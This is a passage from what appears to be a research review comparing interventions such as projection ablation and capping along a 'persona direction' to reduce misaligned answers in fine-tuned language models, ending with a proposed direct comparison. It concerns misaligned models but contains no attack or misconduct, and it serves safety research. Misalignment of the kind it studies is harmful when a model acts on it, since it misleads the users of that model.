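Projection ablation is the hardest of the three methods to rank because tests on misaligned models have compared it only with ablating random directions. That comparison can show that the persona direction matters, but not whether ablation works better than subtraction. The percentages cannot be compared across studies either, because Nadaf's 36% reduction and the 60% reduction Lu and colleagues report for capping come from different models, sources of misalignment and definitions of a bad answer.

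A direct test would apply every edit to the same tokens in one fine-tuned model, using the same persona direction. Experimenters should search over layers and strengths separately for each edit, since ablation and capping usually cover several layers while the mirror method needs only one. They could then plot each edit's misalignment rate among coherent answers against its loss of ability, and compare the losses at equal misalignment rates.
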